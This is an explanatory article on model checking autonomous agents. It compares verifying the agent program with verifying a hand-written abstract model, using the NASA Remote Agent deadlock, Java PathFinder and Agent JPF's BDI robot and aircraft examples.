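# Checking an autonomous agent's program or a model of it: fidelity, speed and when to use each

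## What model checking examines: a program or a model of it

Model checking is an automatic method for deciding whether a system has a given property in every possible run. The user supplies a description of a system with finitely many states and a property written in a formal language. A tool called a model checker then explores every state the system can reach, and either confirms the property or returns a run that violates it. The field began in 1981 with papers by Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and, independently, by Joseph Sifakis in France. Their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009), contrasts the method with the older practice of proving programs correct by hand, which worked for small programs but scaled badly. Engineers now use model checking on circuits, communication protocols and device drivers.

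Model checking has more recently been applied to autonomous agents, such as the software that decides what a robot or an unmanned aircraft does next. A checker can work on the agent's program or on a simpler model of it. Checking the program gives a result about the real code, but it can take hours. Checking a small model can take milliseconds, but the result applies to the code only as far as the model matches it.

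### A small agent and its states

Many agents in this literature are belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. Fisher, Dennis and Webster, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, define beliefs as the agent's information about itself, other agents and its environment, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. In this technical sense, a belief is an entry in a data structure, and the method does not depend on whether the machine has a mind.

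The programmer writes plans, which typically consist of a trigger (often a goal), a guard and a body. The guard is a condition on the agent's own state, such as its beliefs, and the body lists what to do if the guard holds. An interpreter runs the program by repeating a reasoning cycle in which it takes in new perceptions and messages, selects an intention, selects a matching plan and carries out the next step.

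Consider a cleaning robot with one goal, to clean a room, and three possible beliefs: that the room is dirty, that the battery is low and that the robot is stranded. Its program has two plans, here in a notation close to the one Fisher and his co-authors use:

```
Goal(clean) : Belief(dirty), not Belief(low)  <-  Action(vacuum)
Goal(clean) : Belief(low)                     <-  Action(recharge)
```

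With the first plan, the robot vacuums if it believes the room is dirty and does not believe the battery is low. With the second, it returns to its dock whenever it believes the battery is low. In this example, vacuuming either cleans the room or leaves the battery low and the floor still dirty. Recharging always works, and a robot that vacuums on a low battery ends up stranded.

The agent begins in the state Start, where it believes only that the room is dirty. The vacuum plan matches, and vacuuming leads either to Clean, where the agent holds none of the three beliefs, or to Low, where it believes that the room is dirty and the battery is low. In Low, only the recharge plan matches, and recharging leads back to Start. In Clean, the agent has met its goal and does nothing more, so Clean leads to itself. The three beliefs could combine in eight ways, and this program reaches three of these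 combinations.

Such a graph is a Kripke structure. It consists of a set of states S, a transition relation R that gives every state at least one successor, and a labelling L that lists the basic statements true in each state. A run is an infinite path through the graph from the starting state. The changes that appear along a run depend on what counts as one step. Agent JPF (AJPF), a checker for BDI programs, generally evaluates properties at the end of a whole reasoning cycle (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011, *Model checking agent programming languages*). At that level of detail, a belief that the agent adds and drops within one cycle would not appear.

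Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for properties of runs. Its best-known operators are G, meaning "always", and F, meaning "eventually". On a run s₀, s₁, s₂, …, G p is true if p belongs to L(sᵢ) for every i, and F p is true if p belongs to L(sᵢ) for at least one i. A system satisfies an LTL formula when the formula is true on all of its runs. For the robot, G ¬stranded (it never believes that it is stranded) is a safety property, meaning that nothing bad happens. F ¬dirty (at some point it no longer believes that the room is dirty) is a liveness property, meaning that something good happens.

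### The search for a violating run

A checker decides such formulas by searching for a counterexample, a run on which the property's negation is true. If it searches the whole graph without finding one, the property holds. For G ¬stranded, a counterexample is a path to a state labelled "stranded". The checker visits Start, Clean and Low and finds none. For F ¬dirty, a counterexample is a run that stays dirty for ever, which in a finite graph means a reachable loop of dirty states. The checker finds a loop between Start and Low, in which the robot vacuums, runs low, recharges and never finishes. The developer then has to judge whether the plans are at fault or whether no real room would keep the robot busy for ever. Clarke and colleagues note that some people use model checking only to find counterexamples.

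The first result would change if the programmer forgot to include "not Belief(low)" in the vacuum plan. Both plans would then match in Low, and if the interpreter picked vacuuming, the robot would reach a fourth state, Stranded. The counterexample would be the path Start, Low, Stranded.

The search ends only because the checker detects that it has returned to Start. An explicit-state checker stores each state it visits, and when a new state equals a stored one, it goes back to the last untried choice. This comparison, called state matching, is harder with real programs because their memory holds much that doesn't affect their behaviour. Even a counter that goes up every cycle can make every state look new. *Model Checking Programs* (Visser, Havelund and colleagues, 2002) describes how Java PathFinder (JPF), NASA's checker for Java programs, handled this problem. In one example, a loop prints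 "0" for ever and allocates new memory on each pass. The state graph is infinite unless the checker discards memory that the program can no longer reach, in which case two passes cover every state. Storing the states also took too much memory. An early JPF kept each state whole and filled 512 megabytes after about 50,000 states. The developers then stored repeated components only once and referred to them by number, which let the same memory hold millions of states.

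Partial order reduction saves further work by skipping alternative orderings of steps in different threads when the order makes no difference. On one small two-thread program, it cut JPF's state count from 258 to 68.

The main obstacle is still state explosion. A system with n independent true/false variables has 2ⁿ states, so ten variables give 1,024, twenty give about a million and forty give about a trillion. Similarly, n processes with m states each can have mⁿ joint states. Clarke and his co-lecturers suggest that plain enumeration may be adequate for systems of about a million states, or twenty true/false variables. An agent can quickly reach that size if the check has to try every combination of perceptions at every cycle. Visser's team did not expect model checking by itself to scale to programs of much more than 10,000 lines.

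### Two kinds of input

The size of the graph depends on the checker's input. Program model checking takes the executable program and runs it along every possible path. JPF does this for Java with a special virtual machine that can back up to an earlier point and try another choice. AJPF extends JPF to BDI agents and to properties about their beliefs, goals, intentions and actions. Abstract-model checking takes a separate, simpler description of the program, which a person writes by hand or a tool generates. Promela, the input language of the fast explicit-state checker Spin, is a common language for such descriptions. For the cleaning robot, program model checking would run the two plans on their interpreter, with all the data structures the interpreter keeps in memory. A Promela model could describe Start, Low and Clean in a dozen lines.

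Checking a program and checking a model of it differ in their input, but both may involve a graph that is simpler than the program. As AJPF runs a program, it builds a Kripke structure with numbered states and evaluates the LTL formula on that structure. Dennis, Fisher and Webster therefore acknowledge in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification* that their tool already operated on an automatically generated abstraction. The tool spares the developer the work of writing a model and the risk of writing a wrong one. They also see an advantage in certification, since the evidence concerns the system that will go into service. However, a check with AJPF typically takes minutes or hours, and in extreme cases days.

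The extra detail in a program slows checking, but that detail can contain faults. Visser and his co-authors agree that catching errors in a design is cheaper and that designs are easier to analyse, but they object that many errors arise below the level of a design, as when a programmer forgets to protect a stretch of code from interference by another thread. Havelund and Visser add in *Program Model Checking as a New Trend* that a design detailed enough for useful analysis may be nearly as complex as the finished system, and programmers will then skip it and write the code.

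### What an abstraction preserves

Abstraction leaves out or merges details of a program to produce a model with fewer states. Whether a result about the model also holds for the program depends on which runs the model allows.

Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, analyze models that allow every run of the original system and possibly others. A function h maps each original state to a state of the abstract model, merging states whose differences do not matter for the property. If the original can start in s, the abstract model must be able to start in h(s), and if the original can move from s to s′, the abstract model must be able to move from h(s) to h(s′). Every original run then has an abstract counterpart. An LTL formula is a claim about all runs, so if it is true in the abstract model, it is also true in the original, as long as it refers only to facts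 that the merging preserves. A violation in the abstract model may not occur in the original, because the violating run may be one of the extra ones.

Suppose the robot's program stores its charge as a number from 0 to 100, each pass of vacuuming uses 10, and the agent believes the battery is low at 20 or below. A modeller merges all charges above 20 into "not low" and the rest into "low". In the merged graph, a pass that begins at "not low" ends at "not low" or "low" and never with an empty battery, so a proof of G ¬stranded carries over to the program. The merged graph also has a run on which the robot vacuums forever and the battery never runs low, because the graph doesn't record the number of passes. Checking the property "a robot that keeps vacuuming eventually has a low battery" will therefore produce a false alarm, with that run as the counterexample.

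Some abstractions are exact, meaning that any property the model can express is true of the model if and only if it is true of the program. For example, the remainder of a sum or a product depends only on the remainders of the numbers that go into it, so a model that keeps only remainders gives exact answers about the remainders in a program that only adds and multiplies. Clarke, Grumberg and Long combined abstraction with a compact representation of sets of states to verify a processor circuit with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states.

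A model may instead allow only some of the real runs. This happens if the modeller considers only rooms that need three passes or fewer, or if the tool cuts off every run at a fixed depth. VeriSoft, which checks C and C++ code without storing states, limits the depth this way so that its search will end. Any error found on the runs the model allows is real, but a clean result proves nothing about the runs it leaves out.

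JPF's companion abstraction tool shows how a developer can use both kinds of result. It replaces a variable with a true/false statement about it, such as B, "x equals 0". The instruction that adds 1 to x then sets B to false if B was true, and otherwise makes a free choice between true and false. The choice is needed because x might have been −1, but it also allows runs that the original program doesn't have. A run that never reaches such a choice is also a run of the original, so any error on it is genuine. Visser and colleagues therefore search those runs first. If they find no errors, the result is inconclusive, so they then search the runs with choices and replay any error on the original code.

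Many models come with no such guarantee. Somebody reads the code and writes down what seems to matter, as Havelund and Visser did for NASA's Remote Agent spacecraft software with an abstraction "based on informal reasoning". Such a model can both omit runs that the program can produce and include runs that it can't. A developer therefore has to check each reported error against the code, and a result with no errors applies only to the model. For example, if the robot's programmer forgot the guard "not Belief(low)" and the modeller assumed it was there, the checker will prove G ¬stranded for the model even though the program strands the robot.

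Generating the smaller system automatically helps only if the tool does it correctly. Slicing, for example, reduces a program to the statements relevant to a property. If the slice omits a relevant statement, the checker can report that the property holds when it does not.

### Where fidelity can fail

Fidelity is the extent to which a result about what the checker examined also holds for the system that will run. Mismatches in the formal property, the agent program, the interpreter, the environment or the platform can reduce it. Checking the program instead of a model removes the mismatch in the agent program, and also the one in the interpreter if the deployed agent uses the same interpreter as the check. It does not remove mismatches in the formal property, the environment or the platform.

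The property G ¬stranded concerns what the robot believes, so a robot with a faulty sensor can be stuck under a sofa and still satisfy it. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) deliberately accept this restriction in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*. They replace "nothing bad ever happens" with "the agent never believes that something bad happens", because they argue that nobody can guarantee the effects of an action in the real world. They write the replacement as G B ¬bad, where B stands for "the agent believes". Read literally, that formula requires the agent to believe at every moment that nothing bad is happening. The quoted wording requires only that the agent never believe something bad is happening, which would be written G ¬B bad. An agent with no beliefs satisfies G ¬B bad but fails G B ¬bad. The meaning of "believes" also depends on the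 agent language, because in AJPF the language's own implementation determines whether a statement follows from the agent's state.

The interpreter is easy to overlook because it is the same for every program in a language. AJPF works best with interpreters built on its own toolkit, but the standard interpreters are often more efficient and more up to date, so a developer may check an agent on an AJPF interpreter and deploy it on a standard one. Dennis and colleagues compare this to choosing between C compilers, since both interpreters should follow the same definition of the language. The comparison holds if they do, but in their 2011 paper, Dennis and colleagues implemented a variant of the published definition of GOAL, one of the BDI languages, and had not shown that the two were equivalent. The robot program with the missing guard could behave differently on two interpreters. Both plans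 match in Low, so an interpreter that takes the first matching plan strands the robot, while one that takes the last sends it to the dock.

The developer must model the environment whether checking the program or a model of it, because JPF accepts only closed systems, meaning a program together with whatever supplies its inputs. One approach is to give the agent every combination of its possible perceptions, but this covers only the perceptions the developer has listed. More detailed models include assumptions about the world, and Dennis and colleagues warn in their 2013 paper that these can be so deep that even the modellers may not be aware of them.

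Checking the agent program also leaves out parts of the platform it runs on. The action "vacuum" calls ordinary control software for motors and brushes, which is outside the agent program. JPF cannot follow native methods, the parts of a Java program that have no Java bytecode, and it misses an error inside one unless the method's output also causes an error in the Java code. AJPF can check only a single program on a single machine, so a developer whose agents will run on several computers has to simulate the network inside one Java program. The check then covers late or lost messages only if the simulation includes them.

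## NASA's Remote Agent: a hand-written model of spacecraft code

The Remote Agent was an experimental program that controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft for parts of one week in May 1999. Ground staff gave it goals, such as photographing particular asteroids, and it worked out the detailed commands on board. It consisted of a planner, a diagnosis system and an Executive, which carried out the plans by running many tasks at once. In 1997, during development, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center wrote a Promela model of part of the Executive by hand and checked it with Spin. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe that work, and a later check they made after the Executive froze in space, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*.

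### Weeks of modelling, seconds of checking

Tasks on the spacecraft often depend on a condition, such as a camera being on. Before a task brings about such a condition, it must lock the condition in a lock table, which stops other tasks from switching the camera off. A separate database records the spacecraft's current state. If the camera fails while the condition is locked, the table and the database no longer match, and a background process called the daemon must interrupt every task that relies on the camera. The daemon sleeps until the table or the database changes, then compares them.

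The Ames group modelled this machinery by turning about 3,000 lines of Lisp into 500 lines of Promela, which took about 12 person-weeks over six calendar weeks. In *Model Checking for Autonomy Software*, Pecheur divides such work into translation into the checker's language, abstraction (ignoring irrelevant parts) and simplification (shrinking the relevant ones). Translation was slow here because Lisp is much more expressive than Promela. The group abstracted the code by keeping the important operations on the lock table and dropping most other details, and simplified it by limiting the number of tasks and conditions. Checking then took about another week. A typical run explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states in 0.5 to 20 seconds and used 2 to 7 megabytes of memory, so nearly all of the effort was human labour.

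The group checked two properties. The release property requires a task to release all its locks before it ends, and the group expressed it as an assertion at the end of each task. The abort property covers broken conditions, which a task has locked and achieved but which no longer hold. Whenever a condition is broken, the tasks that depend on it must eventually stop, either by themselves or because the daemon aborts them. In LTL, this property has the form G (broken → F informed).

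Spin's search revealed five errors. One violated the release property, three violated the abort property, and the fifth made some code run twice, which was inefficient but harmless. In the release error, the programmers had protected a task against interruption everywhere except while it was releasing its lock. If the condition broke at that moment, the daemon interrupted the task, which then ended with the lock still in place.

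One of the abort errors matters most for what happened later. A signal wakes only processes that are already asleep, so the daemon could miss a change that occurred while it was busy. To prevent this, the programmers gave every kind of event a counter that goes up with each signal. The daemon remembers the total and sleeps only if the total is unchanged:

```
repeat for ever:
    compare the lock table with the database and repair any mismatch
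    if events counted = events remembered:
        sleep until the next signal
    otherwise:
        events remembered := events counted
```

The protection has a gap between the comparison of the two numbers and the sleep. With illustrative numbers, the violating run goes as follows:

| Step | Daemon | Rest of the system | Events counted | Events remembered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks the table and finds no mismatch | | 4 | 4 |
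| 2 | Compares the numbers, which are equal | | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | | A locked condition fails, and the signal wakes nobody | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | Goes to sleep | | 5 | 4 |

A later signal would wake the daemon, which would then find the mismatch. If no signal comes, nothing stops the affected tasks, and the abort property does not hold. The group suggested putting the comparison and the sleep inside a critical section, a stretch of code during which the scheduler cannot switch to another process. Any signal then arrives either before the comparison, which detects it, or after the daemon is asleep, when it wakes the daemon.

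All five errors were also in the Lisp code, so none was a false alarm. But Havelund and colleagues never proved that their abstraction preserved errors, and they acknowledge that it may have left some out. They also decided what to keep in the model before they knew which properties they would check. The model could not reveal errors that needed more tasks than it contained. The effort was therefore very good at finding bugs but provided only weak proof that the code was correct. Chien (2022), in *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*, suggests that a method that needs an expert to translate the software by hand is a hybrid of formal and informal methods.

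The developers acknowledged that testing would probably not have found the concurrency errors. The project's records support this. *Remote Agent Experiment*, by Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, counts 580 problem reports between April 1997 and April 1999, of which 100 concerned the Executive. It attributes only a negligible number to ESL, the layer of Lisp macros whose services the Spin model covered, so the number of reported problems was a poor guide to where the serious faults were.

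### The deadlock in flight

The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on Monday, 17 May 1999. At about seven the next morning, the ground team noticed that the agent had not ordered the engine to stop thrusting as planned. The spacecraft was healthy, but the agent's Executive was no longer making progress. The team used the Executive's low-level commands to collect information, stopped the experiment and had found the cause by late afternoon. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that the plan-execution code was missing a critical section, which allowed two threads to deadlock.

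The two threads took turns, each waiting for a signal from the other before sending one back. One thread kept a copy of an event counter and went to sleep only if the counter still equalled its copy. In flight, the other thread's signal arrived after that comparison but before the sleep, so the first thread missed it and slept. The other thread would not send another signal until it received a reply. In the daemon's case, a later event could still have fixed the problem, but here no other process could send the missing signal, so both threads waited for ever.

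This had not happened in over 300 hours of system-level testing at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Nayak and colleagues report that it had also not happened in thousands of earlier races between the threads on ground platforms. The team could run only 10 tests in four weeks on one of its high-fidelity testbeds. Even many more hours of testing might have missed the fault, because testers do not control the scheduler, and its timing depends on what else the computer is running. A model checker systematically tries every order of steps, including unlikely ones.

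The flight team wrote a patch, but the Deep Space 1 project declined to send it to the spacecraft because it had not been tested enough. The project judged that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur and ran a new six-hour scenario on the unpatched software that Friday. Together, the two runs met all of the experiment's objectives.

The 1997 model had exposed the same error pattern two years before the deadlock, but the programmers wrote the faulty code after the first effort had ended, and nobody modelled it. Havelund and colleagues explain that they had set out to evaluate the technology and had neither the mandate nor the resources to verify the whole Executive. A hand-written model covers only the code that the modeller read, so any code added later needs more modelling. The programmers knew the remedy, since the same pattern occurred in several places and Visser and colleagues report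 that every other instance had its critical section.

### Finding the error again over a weekend

After the deadlock, the flight team gave the Ames group the Executive's source code without saying where the fault was, and challenged the group to see how long formal methods would take to find it. The group knew only that the failure involved a handshake between a planner process and an Executive process. It split into two teams, and one began reading the code on Friday afternoon and extracted roughly 700 lines that looked questionable. On Saturday afternoon it gave these to the other team and explained the control and data structures, but not what it suspected. By Sunday morning the second team had written a small model in Java, and an early version of Java PathFinder reported a deadlock, which turned out to be the one that had occurred in space.

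The abstraction took about two hours, but this figure is hard to compare with the 12 person-weeks of 1997. It covers a fragment that people had already selected, and the modelling team spent most of its time understanding the code. Members of both teams also recognised the pattern from 1997, which greatly narrowed the search. The weekend shows how quickly a model checker can confirm a suspicion about a piece of code, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the checker would have found the fault in code that nobody had read.

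Visser and colleagues later tried to replace the human suspicion with an automatic warning. They added threads to the Java model until it had more than 10⁶⁰ states, far too many to explore. They then ran it with Eraser, an algorithm that looks for data races. Eraser records which locks each thread holds when it uses a shared variable, and warns if no single lock protects every use of that variable. It detected that the planner thread read the event counter without a lock. JPF then explored only the threads involved in that warning and found the deadlock, all within 25 seconds. The experiment tested the search but not the modelling, because the team had built the Java program around a fault it already knew.

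### Replacing the counter

The event counter in the Java model could rise forever, giving the program infinitely many states. For the weekend experiment, the group made it count modulo 3, so that it ran 0, 1, 2 and then 0 again. Havelund and colleagues note that they never proved that this change preserved errors.

This abstraction can cause false alarms and also hide faults. Suppose the programmers have added the missing critical section, a thread's copy of the counter is 0, and three signals arrive while the thread is busy. In the real program the counter is now 3, which differs from the thread's copy, so the thread carries on. In the model the counter is back at 0, so the thread goes to sleep. If no other signal follows, the checker can report a deadlock that the repaired program does not have. The model also omits the real run in which the thread carries on after exactly three signals,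 so the checker would miss any error that occurs only on that run.

In this case the danger was small. If each thread sends one signal and then waits for the reply, the counter never gets three ahead of the copy. The reported deadlock also needs only one badly timed signal, so the wrap-around did not cause it. But these arguments depend on how the program is written, and a modeller who added another thread that sent the same signal would have to check them again.

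Predicate abstraction, the method used by JPF's companion abstraction tool, is a more systematic solution. The program uses the counter only to compare it with the thread's copy, so the user can replace both numbers with the predicate E, the true/false statement "the copy equals the counter". Taking a new copy makes E true. A signal makes E false if it was true. If E was already false, it can become true or stay false, because the copy might have been exactly one above the counter.

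That free choice allows a run in which two signals leave E true and the thread wrongly goes to sleep. Unlike the modulo-3 counter, the free choice removes no real runs, so a proof about the abstract program still applies to the original. The user can remove the false alarm by adding a predicate for "the counter is at least as large as the copy". This predicate is true at the start and stays true after every signal and every new copy. When it is true, adding 1 makes the counter strictly larger than the copy, so E must become false. The abstract program then records whether any signal has arrived since the thread last took a copy, which is exactly the information the thread needs. Havelund and colleagues print generated code that works this way, but their explanation states the comparison in the opposite direction. With the comparison reversed, the rule would fail when the copy was one above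 the counter.

The Ames group's abstraction tool works out these updates itself. It submits logical statements, such as "if the counter is at least the copy, then the counter plus 1 differs from the copy", to the Stanford Validity Checker, a program that tests whether a formula is always true. The tool gives a predicate a definite value only where the checker confirms it, and otherwise allows either value. The user still has to pick the predicates, and a poor selection produces a model too coarse to show whether the property holds.

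### From a translator to a virtual machine

Modelling the code by hand in 1997 took so much work that the Ames group decided to automate it. The first Java PathFinder translated a subset of Java into Promela and left the search to Spin. It was 6,000 lines of Lisp and took eight months to develop. The group chose Java as the input language partly because Lisp's future at NASA was doubtful. The weekend team therefore still had to translate the Executive's Lisp into Java by hand, which its members admit went against the purpose of the tool. Neither check of the Remote Agent took the flight program itself as input.

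Visser and colleagues give two reasons for abandoning translation. Every Java feature needed a counterpart in Promela, but some, such as floating-point numbers, had none. A translator also needs source code, but Java libraries often come only as bytecode, the compiled form that a Java virtual machine runs. For the second version of JPF, the group therefore built its own virtual machine, which executes bytecode directly and can handle any program written purely in Java. The initial system took three person-months to build, and the 2002 version took about fifteen.

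The new design was slower, and Visser and colleagues estimated that Spin was at least ten times faster. An early version of the new JPF examined only about 20 states per second, but better storage of states raised this to between 6,000 and 10,000. Its developers accepted the remaining loss of speed because they wanted a tool that others could understand and extend. They also wanted ordinary programmers to use it. In the slides for *Java Model Checking*, Visser, Havelund and colleagues write that programmers can use a model checker only if it "takes real programs as input". Tech Briefs reports that, despite the limit of about 10,000 lines, users had found errors in concurrent programs of up to 100,000 lines.

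The telecommunications company Lucent used a method between hand modelling and direct execution. Its FeaVer system translated each line of a C program into a line of Promela, using a table written by a person. The table could replace a complicated function call that was irrelevant to the property being checked with an instruction that does nothing. It took some effort to write, but the team could reuse it with small changes whenever the program changed. This method addressed the problem that had left the Remote Agent's new code unchecked, and it kept Spin's speed. FeaVer found 75 errors in Lucent's PathStar server, while the traditional testing team found 5.

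### Whether the detail in code matters

The flight deadlock fits the Ames group's argument that developers must check code as well as designs. A design in which a thread waits unless a new event has arrived would have been correct. Such a design would describe the check and the wait as one step, but the code performed them as two, and the fault lay in the gap between them.

Yet the Ames group found this fault, and an earlier one in the daemon, by checking models. The models contained the gap between the comparison and the sleep because their writers worked from the code and kept the two as separate steps. If they had merged them into one indivisible step, a common way to reduce the number of states, Spin would have found nothing. The Remote Agent therefore supports checking something that keeps the relevant detail of the code, but it does not show that the checker must run the code itself.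 The better argument for running the code is that nobody has to guess in advance which details matter, and a team can check new code without first writing a new model of it. But JPF users still had to abstract a good deal to keep the state space manageable.

Design errors are also hard to separate from coding errors. Visser and colleagues describe the 1997 faults as programming mistakes, such as forgotten critical sections, while Havelund and colleagues report that the Remote Agent's programmers credited the same effort with finding a major design flaw. The Remote Agent grew out of prototypes, so it had no complete design to compare with the code.

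DEOS, an operating system that Honeywell developed for business aircraft, provides a clearer example. Its design contained a subtle error in how it divided processor time between threads, but was not detailed enough to reveal it. Honeywell's developers noticed the error while reading the code, after testing had missed it. They gave the Ames group about 1,000 lines of C++ without saying what was wrong. The group translated the code into Promela and found the error with Spin, then later translated it into Java and found the error again with JPF. The first JPF runs went on for hours without success, but once the group switched on partial order reduction, JPF found the error almost at once. Here too, the decisive step was including the detail from the code, which allowed both kinds of checker to find the error.

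NASA's later missions made only limited use of either kind of checker. Chien finds that their teams verified autonomy software mostly through testing and reviews, along with static analysers, which look for faults in code without running it. One exception was the Mars Science Laboratory, which landed the Curiosity rover. Its engineers used Spin to look for concurrency errors in critical multithreaded code. Chien adds that this required world-class experts in formal methods.

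## Agent JPF: running the agent program along every path

The second version of JPF let Java programmers check their code without translating it first, but developers of BDI agents still had to translate theirs. Researchers at Liverpool and Durham had encoded agents' beliefs and goals in the input languages of existing checkers, and they would have had to repeat much of that work for every new agent language. *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs* (Bordini, Dennis and colleagues, 2008) reported results from AJPF, which avoids the encoding by running the agent program on an interpreter inside JPF.

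### Four layers of software

The top layer is the agent program, which consists of initial beliefs, goals and plans written in a BDI language. Many AJPF experiments use Gwendolen, a small language that came out of the tool's early design work.

The interpreter, a Java program, sits below it. A developer builds it with the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL), a toolkit of Java classes for beliefs, plans, messages and intentions, along with rules for changing them. For example, one rule takes the instruction "add belief b" from the top of an intention and adds b to the agent's beliefs. To implement a language, the developer arranges such rules into the stages of the language's reasoning cycle and writes new ones where necessary. Dennis and colleagues took about two weeks to build an interpreter for GOAL and about one week for SAAPL, another BDI language.

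The interpreter runs on JPF's virtual machine, together with a model of the environment, also written in Java. Since JPF is a Java program, its virtual machine runs on the computer's ordinary Java virtual machine. The ordinary machine also runs AJPF's listener, which JPF notifies of every new state and every backtrack. One line of an agent's plan therefore becomes many Java instructions in the interpreter, and JPF has to do further work on the ordinary machine to carry out each one.

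### Choices, backtracking and steps

JPF creates a choice point wherever a run could continue in more than one way, as Raimondi (2015) explains in workshop slides. This happens when the scheduler could run either of two threads, when the program waits for input, or when it picks randomly from a finite set. JPF saves the state, takes one option and runs all the bytecode up to the next choice point as a unit. When the path ends or reaches a state JPF has already saved, JPF backtracks to the last untried option. Dennis and colleagues describe this exploration as symbolic execution, although JPF runs the agent on actual values.

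JPF recognises a stored state by comparing snapshots of the program's memory, so two states that mean the same thing for the agent must also look the same in memory. JPF would treat the same beliefs in a different order as a new state, so AIL must store every set in a standard order. AIL's developers also tag counters and similar bookkeeping data, which JPF leaves out of the comparison.

The person who writes the interpreter decides what counts as one step of the agent, usually one rule application or one whole reasoning cycle. AJPF re-evaluates the statements in the property after each step, but the listener collects their values only when JPF reports a transition, typically at a scheduling choice or a random choice. If an agent completes several steps between two choices, the listener records only the values from the last step. Bordini and colleagues therefore warn against properties that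 depend on intermediate changes in the agent's state. AJPF also leaves out LTL's "next" operator, partly because it is unclear what the next step of a BDI program should be.

### From beliefs in memory to a graph

AJPF's property language adds five kinds of basic statement to LTL:

| Statement | True when |
|---|---|
| B(a, f) | f follows from the beliefs of agent a |
| Goal(a, f) | f is one of a's current goals |
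| I(a, f) | f is one of a's goals and a has selected a plan for it |
| A(a, f) | the last action that changed the environment was f, and a performed it |
| P(f) | f is perceptible in the environment, whether or not any agent has perceived it |

Users combine these statements with "not", "or", "until" and "release", which are enough to define "always" and "eventually". For example, "eventually p" (F p) means the same as "true until p". Users cannot nest the agent statements, so they cannot write "agent 1 believes that agent 2 believes f".

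To evaluate a statement such as B(a, f), AJPF has to check the agent's beliefs. These are in the memory of a program on JPF's virtual machine, but the listener runs on the ordinary machine underneath. AJPF therefore starts by listing the basic statements in the property and creating an object for each one on both machines. After every step of the agent, the object on JPF's machine searches the agent's beliefs and stores the answer as a true/false value. When JPF reports a transition, the listener's object reads that value, which is much easier than reading a whole set of beliefs across the two machines.

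JPF gives each state a number. The listener builds the Kripke structure by recording these numbers, the transitions between them and the truth values of the basic statements in each state. The Kripke structure is far smaller than the memory it summarises. For example, a state in which an agent holds fifty beliefs may be recorded as the number 12 with two truth values.

AJPF searches this graph for a counterexample to the LTL property. It negates the property and turns the result into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that accepts or rejects infinite runs. It then looks for a run of the graph that the automaton accepts. In the 2008 version, the automaton ran on JPF's own virtual machine. The later design moved it to the ordinary Java virtual machine, which is faster and lets the search revisit the states of a loop as often as the formula requires.

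### An aircraft with three plans

*Two-Stage Agent Program Verification* includes a Gwendolen program for an unmanned aircraft. In slightly simplified notation, it reads:

```
Initial goal: fly
+!fly       : {true}        <-  +airborne
+airborne   : {true}        <-  normal, +normalFlight, +direction(straight)
+collision  : {B airborne}  <-  evade
```

The sign "+!" marks a newly adopted goal, "+" marks a newly added belief, and the braces contain the guard. When the agent adopts the goal fly, the first plan adds the belief that it is airborne. This belief triggers the second plan, which performs the action "normal" and records that the aircraft is in normal flight and heading straight. If the agent then comes to believe a collision will occur, the third plan performs the action "evade", as long as the agent believes it is airborne.

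In the environment model, the aircraft's radar detects a possible collision 90% of the time. AJPF ignores the percentage and explores both outcomes. The property to check is "whenever the aircraft believes there will be a collision, it eventually evades":

G (B(ua, collision) → F A(ua, evade))

The graph below is a simplified version with one possible collision. It merges the smaller steps that AJPF would record separately.

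| State | What has happened | B(ua, collision) | A(ua, evade) | P(collision) | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent starts with the goal fly | no | no | no | 1 |
| 1 | It believes it is airborne | no | no | no | 2 |
| 2 | It is in normal flight | no | no | no | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | A collision threatens and the radar reports it | yes | no | yes | 4 |
| 4 | The aircraft evades and the danger passes | no | yes | no | 4 |
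| 5 | A collision threatens and the radar misses it | no | no | yes | 6 |
| 6 | The danger passes without a manoeuvre | no | no | no | 6 |

A counterexample would be a run on which the aircraft at some point believes there will be a collision and, from then on, "evade" is never its most recent action. The automaton that detects such runs has two states, Waiting and Pending. It can move from Waiting to Pending when B(ua, collision) is true and A(ua, evade) is false, and it can stay in Pending only while A(ua, evade) is false. A run violates the property if the automaton can stay in Pending forever on that run.

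The search passes through states 0, 1 and 2 with the automaton in Waiting. Suppose JPF first takes the option in which the radar works. In state 3 the automaton can enter Pending, but in state 4 the aircraft has evaded, so the automaton cannot stay in Pending. JPF then backtracks to state 2 and takes the other option. In states 5 and 6 the aircraft never believes there will be a collision, so the automaton never enters Pending. No options remain, and the property holds.

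If the programmer had mistyped the third guard as "B cruising", no plan would match in state 3. The aircraft would keep its collision belief but not evade, and AJPF would return that run as a counterexample.

Replacing B(ua, collision) with P(collision) changes the result, because the run 0, 1, 2, 5, 6 now violates the property. In that run, the agent's plans are correct but the radar misses the danger. AJPF can show only that such a run exists, not how likely it is, so Dennis and colleagues exported the graph to the probabilistic checker PRISM and found that the aircraft evades with a probability of 90%.

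The wording of the formula matters just as much. Dennis and colleagues explain the property as "if the aircraft came to believe there would be a collision", but the formula they print does not begin with "always". Without it, the implication applies only to the first state of each run, where this aircraft does not yet believe there will be a collision. Read literally, the printed formula would also hold for a program with no plan for evading a collision.

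The definition of A(a, f) can mislead in a similar way, because an action remains the last action until another replaces it. *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers* (Dennis, Fisher and Webster, 2013) includes the graph for an earlier version of the example. On some of its runs, a second collision becomes perceptible while "evade" is still the last action. A formula requiring the aircraft to eventually evade is already true at that moment, whether or not the aircraft evades again.

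The result also depends on when the environment model allows a collision. If the radar could report one before the agent believed it was airborne, the third plan's guard would be false when the report arrived. Whether the aircraft took evasive action later would depend on how the interpreter handles an event with no applicable plan.

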